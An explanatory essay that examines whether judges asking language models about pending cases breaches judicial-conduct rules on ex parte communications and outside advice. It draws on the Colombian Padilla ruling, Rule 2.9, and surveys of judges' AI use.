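# When judges consult language models, and what the rules on outside advice imply

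## Why do rules limit where a judge may get advice?

Most codes of judicial conduct limit where a judge may look for help while deciding a case. The people who drafted those limits had in mind advice from other people, books and, later, websites. Judges have since begun to put questions to language models, such as ChatGPT. These programs are trained on large amounts of text and write an answer to a typed request (the prompt). Courts and ethics committees are now working out how the older limits apply to them.

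An early, well-documented case comes from Cartagena, Colombia. A mother living in extreme poverty asked her son's health insurer to waive the fees for his autism therapies and pay for his transport to them. She brought a *tutela*, a fast Colombian procedure for protecting fundamental rights, and won in December 2022. The insurer appealed, and Juan Manuel Padilla heard the appeal, according to La Página's news report *Resuelven en Colombia el primer caso jurídico*. On 30 January 2023 he ruled for the boy, and his judgment included four questions he had typed into ChatGPT 3.5, along with the replies. He asked whether an autistic minor is exempt from fees for his therapies, whether courts should grant *tutela* claims in these cases, whether charging the fee is a barrier to health care, and whether the Constitutional Court has ruled favourably in similar cases. Each reply amounted to a yes, with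 some hedging.

The chatbot's first reply cited Law 1753 of 2015, a national development plan, as the source of the exemption. Colombia's Constitutional Court reviewed the case in *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* and found the exemption in two other laws, from 2011 and 2013, and in Decree 1652 of 2022. The court held that Padilla had not breached due process, because he had reached his decision before he used the chatbot.

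Suppose Padilla had phoned a friend who practises health law and asked her the same four questions. Most lawyers would think this wrong, even if the call was not corrupt and the friend knew the field very well. The insurer would have learned of the call only from the judgment, if at all, so it could not have pointed out beforehand that the friend was relying on the wrong statute, that she had once sued the same insurer, or that the judge had misdescribed the family's circumstances to her. A second problem is that "Should courts grant these claims?" is close to asking how to decide the case. A judge who asks a friend that and simply follows the answer has let the friend make the decision, even if the answer is right.

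### Seeing the material, and deciding personally

Parties must be able to see and answer whatever may decide their case. Kenneth Davis, an American scholar of administrative law, gave a well-known defence of this principle, and the committee that drafted the federal *Rules of Evidence* quoted it in its notes. Davis argued that courts use evidence, cross-examination and rebuttal because experience suggests that these are the best way to settle disputes about the facts of a case, so a fair trial depends on the chance to use them against "adverse materials that come to the tribunal's attention". This chance makes rulings more accurate, because the party who stands to lose by an error has the strongest reason to find it. Without it, the loser also has little reason to accept a result that rests on material she never saw, and nothing to point to on appeal.

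An ex parte communication is a communication with the judge about a case without the parties or their lawyers present. Judges have been disciplined for them. The training handout *Ex Parte Communications Court Class* describes a West Virginia case from 1992, in which the state's highest court publicly admonished a judge for telephoning the president of a company that was a party to a case. In a 2009 Ohio case, the state's Supreme Court publicly reprimanded a judge and an assistant prosecutor because the judge had privately asked the prosecutor to prepare the sentencing order in a death penalty case.

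The Ohio case also violates the other principle, that the judge must decide personally. The United Nations' *Commentary on the Bangalore Principles of Judicial Conduct* states that, appeals aside, a judge does not act on the instruction of any third party, "inside or outside the judiciary". The state has given its power to a particular person, whom it appointed and can discipline, and who must step aside if she has a stake in the outcome. The friend on the telephone is not subject to these controls. The same commentary accepts that a judge may still sometimes "pick the brain" of a colleague on a hypothetical basis, so long as the decision remains the judge's own.

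A judge can follow one of the two principles while breaking the other. If he shows the parties an expert's opinion, hears their objections and then copies the opinion out, he has let them be heard but has not decided the case himself. A judge who secretly visits the scene of an accident and thinks hard about what he saw has decided for himself, but the parties had no chance to respond to what he saw.

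### What Rule 2.9 allows

The most explicit rules are American. The American Bar Association publishes a Model Code of Judicial Conduct, which has no force until a state adopts it. Most states have adopted it with changes. Rule 2.9 covers ex parte communications, advice from outsiders and a judge's own investigation of facts. The Nebraska Judicial Branch's *§ 5-302.9. Ex parte communications* and the Missouri Supreme Court's *Ex Parte Communications* (2011) use the same words on all the points that matter here.

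Under paragraph (A), a judge may not "initiate, permit, or consider" ex parte communications about a pending or impending matter, or consider "other communications" made outside the presence of the parties or their lawyers. *AI & the courts*, from the National Center for State Courts, says that a program's output "arguably" falls under those words. Paragraph (A) also lists exceptions, including some for scheduling and emergencies. Under paragraph (B), a Nebraska judge who inadvertently receives a forbidden communication on the substance of a case must promptly tell the parties what was in it and let them respond. Paragraph (C) bars judges from investigating the facts independently, and paragraph (D) requires them to make reasonable efforts to see that staff keep to the rule. A comment extends the ban to communications with "lawyers, law teachers, and other persons who are not participants",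 which would cover a friend the judge telephones.

| Source | Condition | Place in the rule |
|---|---|---|
| The parties' evidence and arguments | All parties or their lawyers take part, as far as reasonably possible | Paragraph (C); comment 1 |
| Court staff | Their function is to help the judge decide cases; the judge makes "reasonable efforts" to avoid facts outside the record and keeps "the responsibility personally to decide" | Paragraph (A)(3) |
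| Other judges | As for staff; in addition, no private discussion with a judge whom a court has disqualified from the case or who could hear the appeal | Paragraph (A)(3); comment 5 |
| A disinterested expert on the law | The advice is in writing; the parties get "advance notice" of the person and the subject, and a reasonable chance to object and respond | Paragraph (A)(2) |
| Legal research | None | The rule does not deal with it |
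| Judicial notice (accepting a fact without evidence) | The fact is one that a court may "properly" notice | Paragraph (C) |

The rules set stricter conditions on advisers who are further from the court. Clerks work under the judge's supervision, so the judge may talk to them freely about the law. An outside expert may know far more than a clerk, but must put the advice in writing and face the parties' objections to it. Legal research carries no conditions, probably because statutes and reported cases are public. The parties can find the same texts and argue about them, and a judge's written reasons normally show which ones mattered. An expert supplies a view of how those texts apply to the dispute at hand, which no library holds.

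States differ on how freely a judge may consult an outside legal expert. Rhode Island Supreme Court's *Rule 2.9 Ex Parte Communications* has no exception for such experts, and neither has Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Rule 2.9 Ex parte communications* (2015). In New York, a judge may take the advice orally, but must then tell the parties who gave it and what its substance was, and let them respond. The New York State Bar Association's ethics column, *Attorney Professional Forum*, discusses this provision in the case of a judge who wants a lawyer to brief him on a topic outside the courtroom. New York Courts' *Opinion 24-155* cites an earlier conclusion by the state's ethics advisers that these conditions do not apply to a legal issue the judge only expects to face in future. A lawyer could therefore explain an issue to the judge in March without the conditions applying, but if a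 case raising it were filed in April, the judge would have to tell the parties about any further briefing and let them respond.

### Facts about the case and facts about the world

The ban on investigating facts cannot cover everything a judge knows, even though it sounds absolute. When a witness mentions a car, everyone in the courtroom assumes without proof that it has an engine and four wheels, as the committee behind the *Rules of Evidence* observed. The committee instead distinguished between "adjudicative" and "legislative" facts, terms that Davis had coined in 1942.

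Adjudicative facts are facts about the parties and events in the case: who did what, where, when, how and why. Whether the mother in Cartagena could afford the therapy fees is an adjudicative fact. Legislative facts are general facts about the world that a court uses in deciding what the law is or should be. The committee's example comes from *Hawkins v. United States* (1958), in which the Supreme Court kept the old rule that one spouse could not testify against the other in a criminal trial, reasoning that such testimony would probably "destroy almost any marriage". This claim is about marriages in general, and the Court needed it to settle a rule for everyone.

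Adjudicative facts normally go through the full trial process. Rule 201, the federal rule on judicial notice, lets a court skip that process only when a fact is beyond reasonable dispute. The committee wanted no such limit for legislative facts. It borrowed a description of how judges research the law, in which the judge is "unrestricted in his investigation and conclusion", and applied it to legislative facts as well. Davis opposed such a limit because he thought judge-made law would stop growing if judges could think only about indisputable facts, since the facts that matter to hard legal questions are nearly always open to dispute. Some states include the distinction in their conduct rules. The Massachusetts rule confines judicial notice to "adjudicative facts", and a committee note to Maryland's rule, *Ex Parte Communications*, excludes judicial notice of legislative facts and of law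 from the rule's scope.

This freedom carries a risk, because a mistaken legislative fact can shape the law for people who had no part in the case. The committee itself conceded that the claim about marriages in *Hawkins* was "scarcely" indisputable. Parties can respond through the usual briefs and arguments, but that protects them only if they know what the judge has been reading. The line between legislative and adjudicative questions is also not always clear. Padilla's third question, on whether fees are a barrier to care, is legislative if it concerns autistic children in general and adjudicative if it concerns this boy. ChatGPT's reply mixed the two, saying that fees could be a barrier "in some cases", especially for people with little income.

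### The same limits in other codes

American federal judges have their own code, the Judicial Conference's *Code of Conduct for United States Judges* (2019). Under Canon 3A(4), litigants should have "the full right to be heard according to law". The ban on ex parte communications follows from that right, as does an exception for disinterested legal experts on nearly the same terms as in Rule 2.9. Only the commentary permits judges to consult staff and other judges. The canon has no counterpart to Rule 2.9(C), so limits on a federal judge's own factual research must come mainly from the law of evidence.

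The nearest thing to a common international code is the set of principles that a group of chief justices drafted in Bangalore in 2001. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime's 2018 edition of *The Bangalore Principles of Judicial Conduct* has no list of permitted advisers. It calls for judges to be free of "extraneous influences" from any source, and independent of their colleagues in decisions they must make alone. The commentary is stricter than Rule 2.9 in one respect, because it allows only litigants and their advocates to try to influence a court, and only publicly, in the courtroom. That passage is about pressure from ministers, journalists and relatives, so it probably should not be read as excluding disinterested experts, although its literal wording would.

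Continental European systems treat the matter mainly as a procedural right of the parties. Article 103 of Germany's Basic Law guarantees everyone a hearing in court. Article 16 of France's Code of Civil Procedure requires the judge to let both sides debate the material in the case, and to invite their comments before relying on a new legal ground that the judge has raised. This is stricter than the American Rule 2.9, which does not require a judge to warn the parties about a decisive precedent that she found herself. The European Court of Human Rights applied similar thinking in *Beaumartin v. France*, which the Bangalore commentary summarises. A French court had asked the foreign minister what a treaty meant, a purely legal question, and had ruled accordingly. The European Court held that the parties had not had a hearing before an independent tribunal, because the minister's view decided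 the case and they could not challenge it.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, each token being a word or a fragment of one. It uses a very large set of numbers, adjusted during training, to calculate from the prompt and the text so far a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. The pick usually involves some chance, so two people who type the same sentence can get different replies. Replies can also change with the exact wording, earlier messages in the conversation and any changes the company has made to the model. Colombia's Constitutional Court ran a small test in March 2024, thirteen months after Padilla's ruling, in which three of its staff put his questions to ChatGPT 3.5 from separate accounts. The one who copied his wording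 on the fee exemption got a reply that rules vary by country. A colleague who first typed that she was a Colombian labour judge got a reply about Colombian law, which said the exemption might depend on the type of disability and the family's means. When asked about earlier Constitutional Court rulings, the program gave the "judge" a plain yes but told the other colleague that it had no real-time access to any court's case law. Each version was run only once, so nobody can tell how much of the difference came from chance and how much from the introduction. Still, Padilla could easily have received a different answer to print.

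A general chatbot working alone does not look up statutes. It writes from patterns learned in training, which may be how a real law came to be attached to the wrong subject. The law in Padilla's judgment is one digit away from Law 1751 of 2015, which does regulate the right to health. Training data also ends at some date. In the third staff member's session, the program gave January 2022 as its limit, months before Decree 1652 was issued in August of that year. A legal research tool built on a language model first searches a database of cases and statutes and puts the passages it finds into the prompt. The model then writes an answer from them, usually with links. This brings in recent law and reduces hallucinations, which are confident false statements such as a citation to a case that does not exist. Hallucinations and other errors can still occur, because the search can miss the leading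 case and the model can misstate a passage. Many general chatbots now search the web as well, so the practical difference is increasingly which collection the software searches and how reliable that collection is. Links also let the parties open the same sources as the judge and argue about what is in them.

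## How many judges use language models, and for what?

Federal judges in the United States use legal research tools built on language models more than general chatbots, and most use neither in a typical week. The best evidence comes from Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*. They drew a stratified random sample of 502 judges from a list of 1,738 active federal judges, randomly choosing about 29% of each of four types of judge so that the sample would have the same mix as the bench. In December 2025 they emailed the sample a short questionnaire, and 112 judges replied. Linna says in Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026) that the team knows of no earlier study of federal judges' AI use with a random sample.

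| Type of judge | Emailed | Replied | Use a tool weekly or daily | Have never used one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bankruptcy (insolvency cases) | 92 | 31 (33.7%) | 10 | 11 |
| Magistrate (mostly preliminary matters) | 177 | 32 (18.1%) | 7 | 12 |
| District (trials) | 182 | 43 (23.6%) | 6 | 20 |
| Appeals | 51 | 6 (11.8%) | 2 | 0 |
| All | 502 | 112 (22.3%) | 25 | 43 |

Judges reported how often they used each of twelve listed tools at work. While 61.6% had used at least one, only 22.4% used one weekly or daily. The most widely used was the AI research feature in Westlaw, a large database of cases and statutes, which 38.4% had used. ChatGPT came next at 28.6%, and nobody used it daily.

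Legal research was the most common purpose, at 30.0%, followed by reviewing documents at 15.5%. Five judges said they used AI to "inform decisions" and two to "make decisions". These were checkbox answers, so it is unclear what those judges meant. About half the judges ticked "I don't use AI in my work", but fifteen of them had just reported using one of the named tools, three of them weekly. Perhaps some of them do not think of a feature inside Westlaw as AI.

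Judges also set the rules for their law clerks and other staff. A third permit AI (7.4% encourage it and 25.9% allow it), 20.4% formally prohibit it, 17.6% discourage it and 24.1% have no official policy. The remaining few have no staff. The judges disagree less than these labels suggest. One judge who encourages AI has a firm policy against using it to generate orders or opinions, while one who formally prohibits it lets clerks use it for legal research in Westlaw, so clerks in the two chambers may be working under much the same rule.

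### How far the figures can be trusted

Jaitley and colleagues put the margin of error at 9 percentage points either way for a question on which judges split evenly. That margin covers only random sampling error. The 390 judges who did not reply are a larger source of uncertainty. If none of them had ever used an AI tool, the true share in the sample would be about 14%, and if all of them had, it would be about 91%. Neither extreme is likely, but we cannot tell from the survey whether its estimate is too high or too low. Judges who like AI may have been more likely to respond. Others may have kept quiet about using it, since the press had recently reported on judges whose opinions contained AI errors, and several respondents mentioned those reports.

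All six appeals judges who replied had used a tool, but six replies from a group of 177 are too few to show that appeals judges are more likely than other judges to use one. The margin of error is 39 percentage points either way, even if the 45 who were asked but did not reply had reasons unrelated to AI. The figures for clerks are also weak, because they come from the judges. Judges reported that clerks in 39.8% of chambers use AI for legal research, but some wrote that they did not know what their clerks did.

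The survey also left out state judges, who make up most of the country's judges, and it is now a year old. Axios' *May (A)I approach the bench?* (2026) still relied on the survey's figures in July. Only partial counts exist for state courts. CalMatters' *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* (2026) reported in May that 51 California courts had answered the outlet's records requests, and roughly a dozen of them said they used AI tools from LexisNexis, Thomson Reuters or Microsoft.

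Brazil has more thorough counts, though most are of courts rather than judges. The National Council of Justice (CNJ), which oversees court administration, reported in *Relatório de IA no Poder Judiciário Nacional* (2025) that 33 of the 51 courts that responded (65%) had an AI project in operation. Its *Mapeamento de IA no Poder Judiciário* (2025) lists 157 projects, more than four-fifths of which began in 2024 or 2025. Generative AI was the most common type. By July 2026, *IA já está em 59% dos órgãos públicos* (Camargo 2026) had reported AI in 94% of the judiciary. The two percentages come from different surveys, so the gap between them is not a reliable measure of growth. A court also counts as a user whether one clerk or every judge has the tool.

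At a meeting in December 2025, the CNJ heard that 20% relied on personal accounts, free or paid, and that 28% kept no automatic record of AI use in judicial decisions (CNJ, 2025). Only 5.5% of Brazilian judges systematically say when they have used AI, according to CNJ data reported by Motta (2026) in *Uso de IA por juízes dispara, mas falta de transparência é lacuna*, so searching published judgments for disclosures would miss most AI use.

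### Editing, timelines and summaries

Some judges use a model only to polish what they have written. One told Jaitley and colleagues that the model mostly answered questions about grammar and word choice. Three had used AI to edit documents filed in cases. The judge has already written out the reasoning by then, so the main danger is that a small edit changes the meaning, such as by replacing "may" with "must" in an order.

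Other judges have a model make a timeline of a case. In *Judges On AI*, US District Judge Alan Albright describes how AI could organise materials for hearings and opinions, leaving judges more time for the issues in dispute. A judge can check each date in a timeline against its source document, but finding an event that the model left out takes longer.

Omissions are a particular concern when judges use AI to summarise documents. One respondent called AI a "huge time saver" for summarising trial transcripts and finding particular testimony in them. Another had heard from a colleague about a summary that included a witness who never testified. That story is second-hand, and checking the transcript would expose the error. A missing argument is harder to notice, because the judge would have to read the whole document to find it, which the summary was meant to avoid.

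In the First-tier Tribunal's *VP Evans & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2025), British tax judge Christopher McNall explained in detail how he had used AI summaries. He wrote at the end of the decision that he had used AI in producing it, for the first time. The case involved eleven appeals, worth about £15 million in all, over capital gains tax on arrangements involving trusts in New Zealand and Mauritius. The taxpayers wanted the tax authority, HMRC, to hand over five categories of documents. McNall ordered HMRC to search again for tax returns and related forms and to disclose a narrower range of letters than the taxpayers had requested, but he refused them HMRC's internal papers and its correspondence with foreign tax authorities.

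McNall thought the case was "well-suited" to using a language model. He had one procedural question to decide, and the parties had agreed that he could do so without a hearing. Their positions were all in their written submissions and the attached papers. He had heard no evidence and did not have to judge whether anyone was honest. He also cited a 2024 direction in which the head of the UK's tribunals encouraged judges to use any available tools that help them produce decisions quickly.

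The tool was Microsoft's Copilot Chat, which British judges can use through a private judicial account. McNall used it mainly to summarise the documents. He treated the summaries as a first draft, satisfied himself that they were accurate, and did no legal research with the tool. He wrote that weighing the arguments and framing the order had been "entirely mine".

Unlike Padilla in Colombia, McNall didn't include his prompts or the tool's replies, so readers have to trust his account. He probably read the submissions closely, since he remarks that the taxpayers said the internal papers "may", not "will", be significant. He doubted HMRC's first search partly because the taxpayers had eight documents from 2002 that were missing from HMRC's list. If a summary had omitted this, it could still have been accurate, but the taxpayers would have had a weaker case for a second search.

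### Research and questions for counsel

Most judges who described their research to Jaitley and colleagues use AI as a starting point. They ask a broad question, see which cases come up and then read those cases. One uses it for legal questions that are "very ancillary to the core issues". Another said that a law clerk finished a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool to write one on the same question. The tool's memo cited eleven cases, ten of which did not exist. The judge did not know which tool it was. Looking up the cited cases would reveal any fake ones, but finding real cases that the tool missed requires a separate search.

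Some judges also use language models to research questions outside the law. One judge's chambers use AI for background on controlled substances, technology and investigative techniques. A Dutch court in Gelderland used ChatGPT to estimate how long solar panels last. In *Ross*, an appeals judge in Washington, DC, asked ChatGPT about the danger to a dog left in a hot car. In *Snell* and *Deleon*, a federal appeals judge asked models what disputed words mean.

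The published figures imply that at least five of the 110 judges who answered had used a model to prepare questions for a hearing. To suggest a useful question, the model has to find a weak point in someone's case, which is part of the judge's own job. Lawyers at least hear the question and can answer it, but they cannot answer one that the judge never asks because the model did not suggest it.

### Tools that draft rulings

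Only two of the 110 judges had used AI to draft documents filed in cases, such as orders and opinions. Federal judges in Mississippi and New Jersey had recently withdrawn error-filled rulings that their staff had drafted with AI, which may have discouraged others. Some courts are nevertheless adopting AI drafting tools. Brazil's Superior Tribunal de Justiça, the country's highest court for most non-constitutional questions, planned to train its justices to use its Logos tool, which produces case reports and draft decisions (Bonin, 2026, *STJ vai treinar ministros do tribunal sobre uso de inteligência artificial*).

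Such tools appeal to judges mostly because of the volume of work. Roberto Luiz Corcioli Filho, a judge in São Paulo, told Galf that he moved to a civil court only because he was willing to build AI into the work (*Judiciário vive transição da IA sob entusiasmo, desconfiança e desafios para controle*, 2026). He described the caseload as absurdly large and repetitive, but said that he does not delegate blindly and that his team always checks everything.

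Two large California courts are testing a tool from the company Learned Hand that combines models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The Los Angeles County court began its pilot in February 2026 under a contract worth roughly $314,000. Its executive officer, David Slayton, told CalMatters that six civil judges and their research attorneys use the tool mainly for research, summaries of motions and help with tentative rulings. These are provisional decisions that a California judge may issue before a hearing so that lawyers know what to argue against. The tool can also draw on samples of a judge's writing, according to KFI AM 640's *L.A. County Courts Test AI Tool to Help Judges Write Rulings* (2026). Riverside County's court is testing the tool more cautiously, under a $10,000 agreement. Seven staff attorneys use it, mostly for research memos, and the court says they do not draft tentative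 rulings with it.

A Los Angeles court spokesperson said that the tests used motions judges had already decided, but the contract also allows tests on live cases. It covers criminal motions to exclude evidence and to challenge a conviction after trial. At a lunch in March, two senior judges told colleagues that the tool might one day help with petitions under the state's Racial Justice Act, which lets people challenge convictions or sentences they believe were affected by racial bias. One judge at the lunch took this to mean that the tool could write tentative decisions on whether a petition should go forward, and worried that courts would "get stuck to that initial analysis". Slayton and Learned Hand's founder, Shlomo Klapper, denied any such plan, though the court later confirmed that the contract permits this use.

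Klapper argues that courts cannot hire people fast enough to keep up with their cases. He concedes that his tool may be biased but says people can test a machine for bias, which he sees as an advantage over human judges. The argument would be stronger if outsiders could see the tests. As of May 2026, the company said it tested for bias and accuracy but had published no results.

### Which uses can change the outcome most?

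A model has more influence on a case when the judge relies on it for more of the weighing and when its mistakes are harder to notice. The tasks below are in rough order, from least influence to most.

| Rank | Task | How it could change the result | How someone could catch an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Editing the judge's own text | A changed word alters an order | Compare the two versions |
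| 2 | Building a timeline | A date is wrong or an event is missing | Check the documents |
| 3 | Summarising submissions or evidence | An argument or a fact disappears | Read the originals |
| 4 | Legal research | The judge applies the wrong law or misses a leading case | Open the cited cases and search again |
| 5 | Preparing questions for counsel | The hearing concentrates on the wrong issue | Let the lawyers raise other points |
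| 6 | Drafting reasons for a result the judge has chosen | Fluent prose hides a flaw that the judge would have found while writing | Test each step against the record |
| 7 | Answering a disputed question of fact or meaning | If the case turns on that question, the answer may decide it | Show the parties the answer and hear their response |
| 8 | Proposing the result | The judge starts from the model's conclusion | Reach a provisional view before asking |

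This order is a rule of thumb, and some cases will not fit it. For example, one wrong date in a timeline can end a claim that is barred after three years. Research and questions for counsel could reasonably swap places, since a wrong precedent can lose a case, while lawyers can answer a question they hear. Timing also matters, because Padilla's question about whether courts should grant such claims would belong at the top of the scale if he had asked it before deciding.

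## Is asking a language model an improper private communication?

Rule 2.9(A) contains nothing about software, and no court or ethics committee appears to have decided whether it forbids judges from asking a language model about a case. Browning (2025), in *The Dawn of the “AI Judge”?*, knew of only two judicial ethics opinions on AI of any kind as of spring 2025. The arguments on both sides therefore rest on the rule's wording and on older cases in which judges sought help from people.

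### The wording of the rule

Paragraph (A) bans ex parte communications and also bans considering "other communications made to the judge" without the parties or their lawyers present.

Traditionally, an ex parte communication is one "in which only one party is engaged", as Brotherton (1992) wrote for the majority in *In the Matter of Tod J. Kaufman*. In that case, West Virginia's highest court admonished Judge Kaufman for telephoning a hospital's president. Kaufman was deciding whether an injured child should receive all of a $20,000 insurance payment or share it with the hospital and others who had treated her. He said he called to make sure the president would attend the next hearing. The president wrote in a memo the next day that the judge clearly wanted the hospital to change course on collecting its bill. The court did not decide whose account was right, because the call alone broke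 the rule.

Under that definition, a judge who questions a chatbot has not had an ex parte communication, because no party took part. Some states use a broader definition. In a comment to its rule, the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court includes communications between the judge and "another person who is not a participant in the proceeding". Even that definition may not cover a chatbot, because a program is not a person.

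The ban on "other communications" avoids the argument about what *ex parte* means. Florida's code has a similar ban, and the state's Supreme Court emphasised those words when it admonished Judge Joseph Baker. Baker had presided over a dispute between a software company and a Disney subsidiary, according to the court's *Inquiry Concerning a Judge* (2002). To help work out damages, he asked computer consultants whether there was a practical way to estimate the cost of upgrading the company's original program to match the modified version Disney used. He later told a disciplinary panel that he could not remember whom he had asked or what they had said, although he had since learned that one was his son-in-law and another a friend.

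Baker's consultants gave their views only because he asked for them. A reply can therefore be "made to the judge" even when the judge started the conversation, as happens in nearly every exchange with a chatbot. But a judge breaks this second ban by considering the reply, so a judge who typed a question and then disregarded the answer would not have broken it.

A judge who asks a language model only general questions, without names or facts from the case, may still break the rule, as the Supreme Court of Tennessee's decision in *Jeanie Holsclaw v. Ivy Hall Nursing Home, Inc* (2017) suggests. Holsclaw had sued a nursing home, alleging that it fired her in retaliation, and the home wanted a rehabilitation counsellor to examine her and testify about other jobs she could do. Judge Jean Stanley knew little about that profession, so on the morning of the hearing she telephoned a department director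 at the University of Tennessee to ask what the qualification involved and whether he could suggest a neutral expert. She did not discuss the home's proposed expert or the facts of the dispute. The Supreme Court still held that the call was an ex parte communication about a pending matter, because Stanley was about to decide whether to order the examination. It also held that she had independently investigated the facts. If she had instead asked a chatbot "What do rehabilitation counsellors do?", the question would have concerned the pending matter just as much.

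The hardest word to apply is "communication", which ordinarily means that a sender intends to tell somebody something. The comment to Rule 2.9 refers to "lawyers, law teachers, and other persons", and the judges in all three cases had spoken to people. Engineers build a language model, but none of them writes the answer or knows that a judge has received it. Still, people call an automatic email from a bank a communication. The parties also have the same difficulty responding to advice they have not seen, whether a person or a program wrote it.

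Drafters can extend the ban when technology changes. A comment in the version published by the Illinois Judicial Inquiry Board applies it to "communications made or posted on social media", which would include a post addressed to nobody in particular. But the comment does not mention AI, and a court could reasonably infer that banning something so different from a conversation with a person would also require an amendment. The narrow reading fits the text better, while the broad reading better fits the rule's purpose, at least when the judge gives the model's answer some weight.

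### The argument that it is improper

Scher (2025) makes the fullest argument for the broad reading in *Beyond Words*, written while he was a law student at the University of Southern California. He works mainly from the federal code, and accepts that it does not define an ex parte communication and that the traditional definition involves a party. He argues that if the term covers communication with any third party, consulting a model about a pending case probably counts as one.

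He gives two reasons for treating a model differently from a website. Everyone who opens an online article sees the same text, but two people who type the same prompt into a model are unlikely to get the same answer. An exchange with a model also resembles a conversation, since the judge asks a question and receives a reply.

The point about personal answers is stronger because it bears on the parties' right to respond. If a judge relies on an article, the losing party can find it and explain what is wrong with it, but she cannot do that with an answer that existed only on the judge's screen. The point about conversation is weaker because a company could replace the chat window with a search box and a button without changing anything the judge reads. It would be strange if the ethics of the search depended on the design of the page.

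Scher also expects judges to say that they meant well, and he argues that good intentions are no defence. Kevin Newsom, the federal appeals judge who asked models about disputed words in *Snell* and *Deleon*, was trying to solve a problem that dictionaries had left open, and nobody suggests that he wanted to help one side. Scher cites the Kaufman case, which he reads fairly. Kaufman had wanted two other judges to testify that judges commonly telephoned parties, mostly to speed cases along. Brotherton answered that "the end does not justify the means". He also cited a Wisconsin case in which the state's Supreme Court suspended a judge for ninety days without pay for private talks with one side's lawyer, although the judge said he had not intended to give anyone an advantage.

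But motive matters only after someone has shown a forbidden communication, and the Kaufman case is little help there because its definition requires communication with a party. Baker's case supports the broad reading much better, because the consultants were outsiders and the court relied on the ban on "other communications". Scher uses Baker's case only to argue about who counts as a legal expert.

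Scher's remaining argument is about appearances. The public may distrust a ruling that a machine influenced, and a judge may welcome the answers that suit her and ignore the others. But judges can also be selective with dictionaries, and Scher himself describes judges who shop among them for a convenient definition. Selective reading is a good reason to be careful with any source, but it doesn't determine whether a source is a communication.

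The National Center for State Courts (NCSC) is more cautious, saying only that the rule "arguably" covers a program's output. Its guidance comes from a team that the states' chief justices and court administrators set up. Scher calls his argument novel, but an earlier version of this guidance, dated May 2024, had already raised the possibility (National Center for State Courts, 2024). The team reasoned that many AI results have "built-in biases" and do more than summarise case law.

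This is not a very good reason, because plenty of legal textbooks are slanted, and a judge who reads one is still doing legal research. The NCSC has a better argument when it applies a different rule, on external influences, to a judge who relies on a program's opinion about legal policy. A judge who adopts such an opinion may have given up part of the decision, whether or not the program's output counts as a communication.

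The team probably did not mean that every prompt about a case is misconduct, since the same guidance tells judges to learn to write better prompts for ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot and to work out which tasks AI could improve. Most of its other advice is about using the tools properly. It says judges should understand what a company does with the text they enter, keep confidential and draft material out of open systems, supervise their staff's use, and watch for bias if they use AI to screen job applicants.

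### The argument that it is ordinary research

A judge's private communication with a neutral adviser can still be improper. The university director in Tennessee had no apparent stake in the case, and the nursing home that complained about the call had won the motion that the call was about, but the court still found a breach. People who think judges may use language models often begin with the fact that software has no stake in a case. That fact is not enough, so the defence has to be that a model is not a human adviser at all.

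That defence is more convincing when the judge is researching the law, because Rule 2.9 puts no conditions on legal research. Search engines already tailor their results to a user's location and history. Two judges who type different words into Westlaw will see different lists of cases, and nobody regards those lists as private communications. Scher compares a model's answer with a web article, but for most legal research the fairer comparison is with the page of search results that led to the article.

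A model's answer still differs from ordinary search results because its explanation of what a case means is tailored too. Two judges who find the same case by different routes will read the same words, and the parties can read them as well. A judge who uses a model's answer to find cases and then reads them has done something very close to an ordinary search. It is harder to call it a search if she relies on the explanation and never opens the cases.

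A complete ban would also be difficult to follow, because publishers have put language models into databases that judges have used for decades. Westlaw's AI research feature was the most widely used tool in the survey of federal judges by Jaitley and colleagues. Under a strict reading of the rule, a judge could read a list of search results but not the AI-generated summary above it. Common practice is not a defence, as Kaufman learned, but a disciplinary body would probably hesitate to adopt a reading under which so many judges have broken the rule.

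The ethics bodies that have written about AI also seem to assume that some use is allowed. The National Center for State Courts (2024) summarised opinions from West Virginia and Michigan. West Virginia, which admonished Kaufman, lets judges use AI for research but says they should never use it to decide the outcome. It calls drafting opinions or orders "a gray area". Michigan's opinion stresses that judges must keep up with technology and know its benefits and risks.

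In *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Pennsylvania Judicial Ethics Advisory Board accepts that AI may be useful for preliminary research and drafting. The board discusses the rules on competence, supervision, impartiality and the right to be heard, but never mentions Rule 2.9, so it leaves open whether asking a language model is an improper private communication. The guidance still gives judges some protection, since disciplinary authorities in Pennsylvania may take into account that a judge followed it. A judge who wants more protection can ask for an advisory opinion, and complying with one carries "substantial weight".

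Scher discusses the exceptions for legal experts and court staff, but not Rule 2.9(A)(5), which allows any ex parte communication that is "expressly authorized by law". The Model Code counts court rules as law. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court has had a policy in force since 8 December 2025 that lets judges and court staff use generative AI for certain work. A judge there could argue that the policy authorises her questions even if they are ex parte communications. A sceptic could answer that permission to use software is not express permission to take private advice about a case. The usual examples of this exception are drug courts and mental health courts, where the judge works closely with treatment providers. Still, a state's highest court could remove the doubt with one sentence in its AI policy.

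Even if asking a model a question breaks the rule, the ruling will not necessarily be overturned. Stanley told the parties about her telephone call at the hearing that same day, and nobody objected. Five weeks later, the nursing home asked her to step aside. An appeals court said she had to, but the Supreme Court of Tennessee disagreed, because she had been open about the call, had sought only general information and had given a reasonable person no cause to doubt her impartiality. It added that a judge should preferably notify the parties and get their consent first. Page (2017), dissenting in *Jeanie Holsclaw v. Ivy Hall Nursing Home, Inc*, would have removed her from the case, although he too saw no sign of bias.

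### Could a model be a disinterested expert on the law?

The exception for disinterested legal experts in Rule 2.9(A)(2) might let a judge consult a model openly. A model easily meets the requirement that the advice be in writing, but the other conditions are harder to meet.

Scher argues that general chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are not experts on the law. He cites Baker's case and *Holsclaw* as guides to who qualifies, but neither court had to decide that question. Baker never claimed the exception, and in *Holsclaw* both sides agreed that the university director was not a legal expert. The cases confirm that advice about software or job qualifications is not advice on the law, but they are much less useful for deciding whether a system that answers legal questions is a legal expert.

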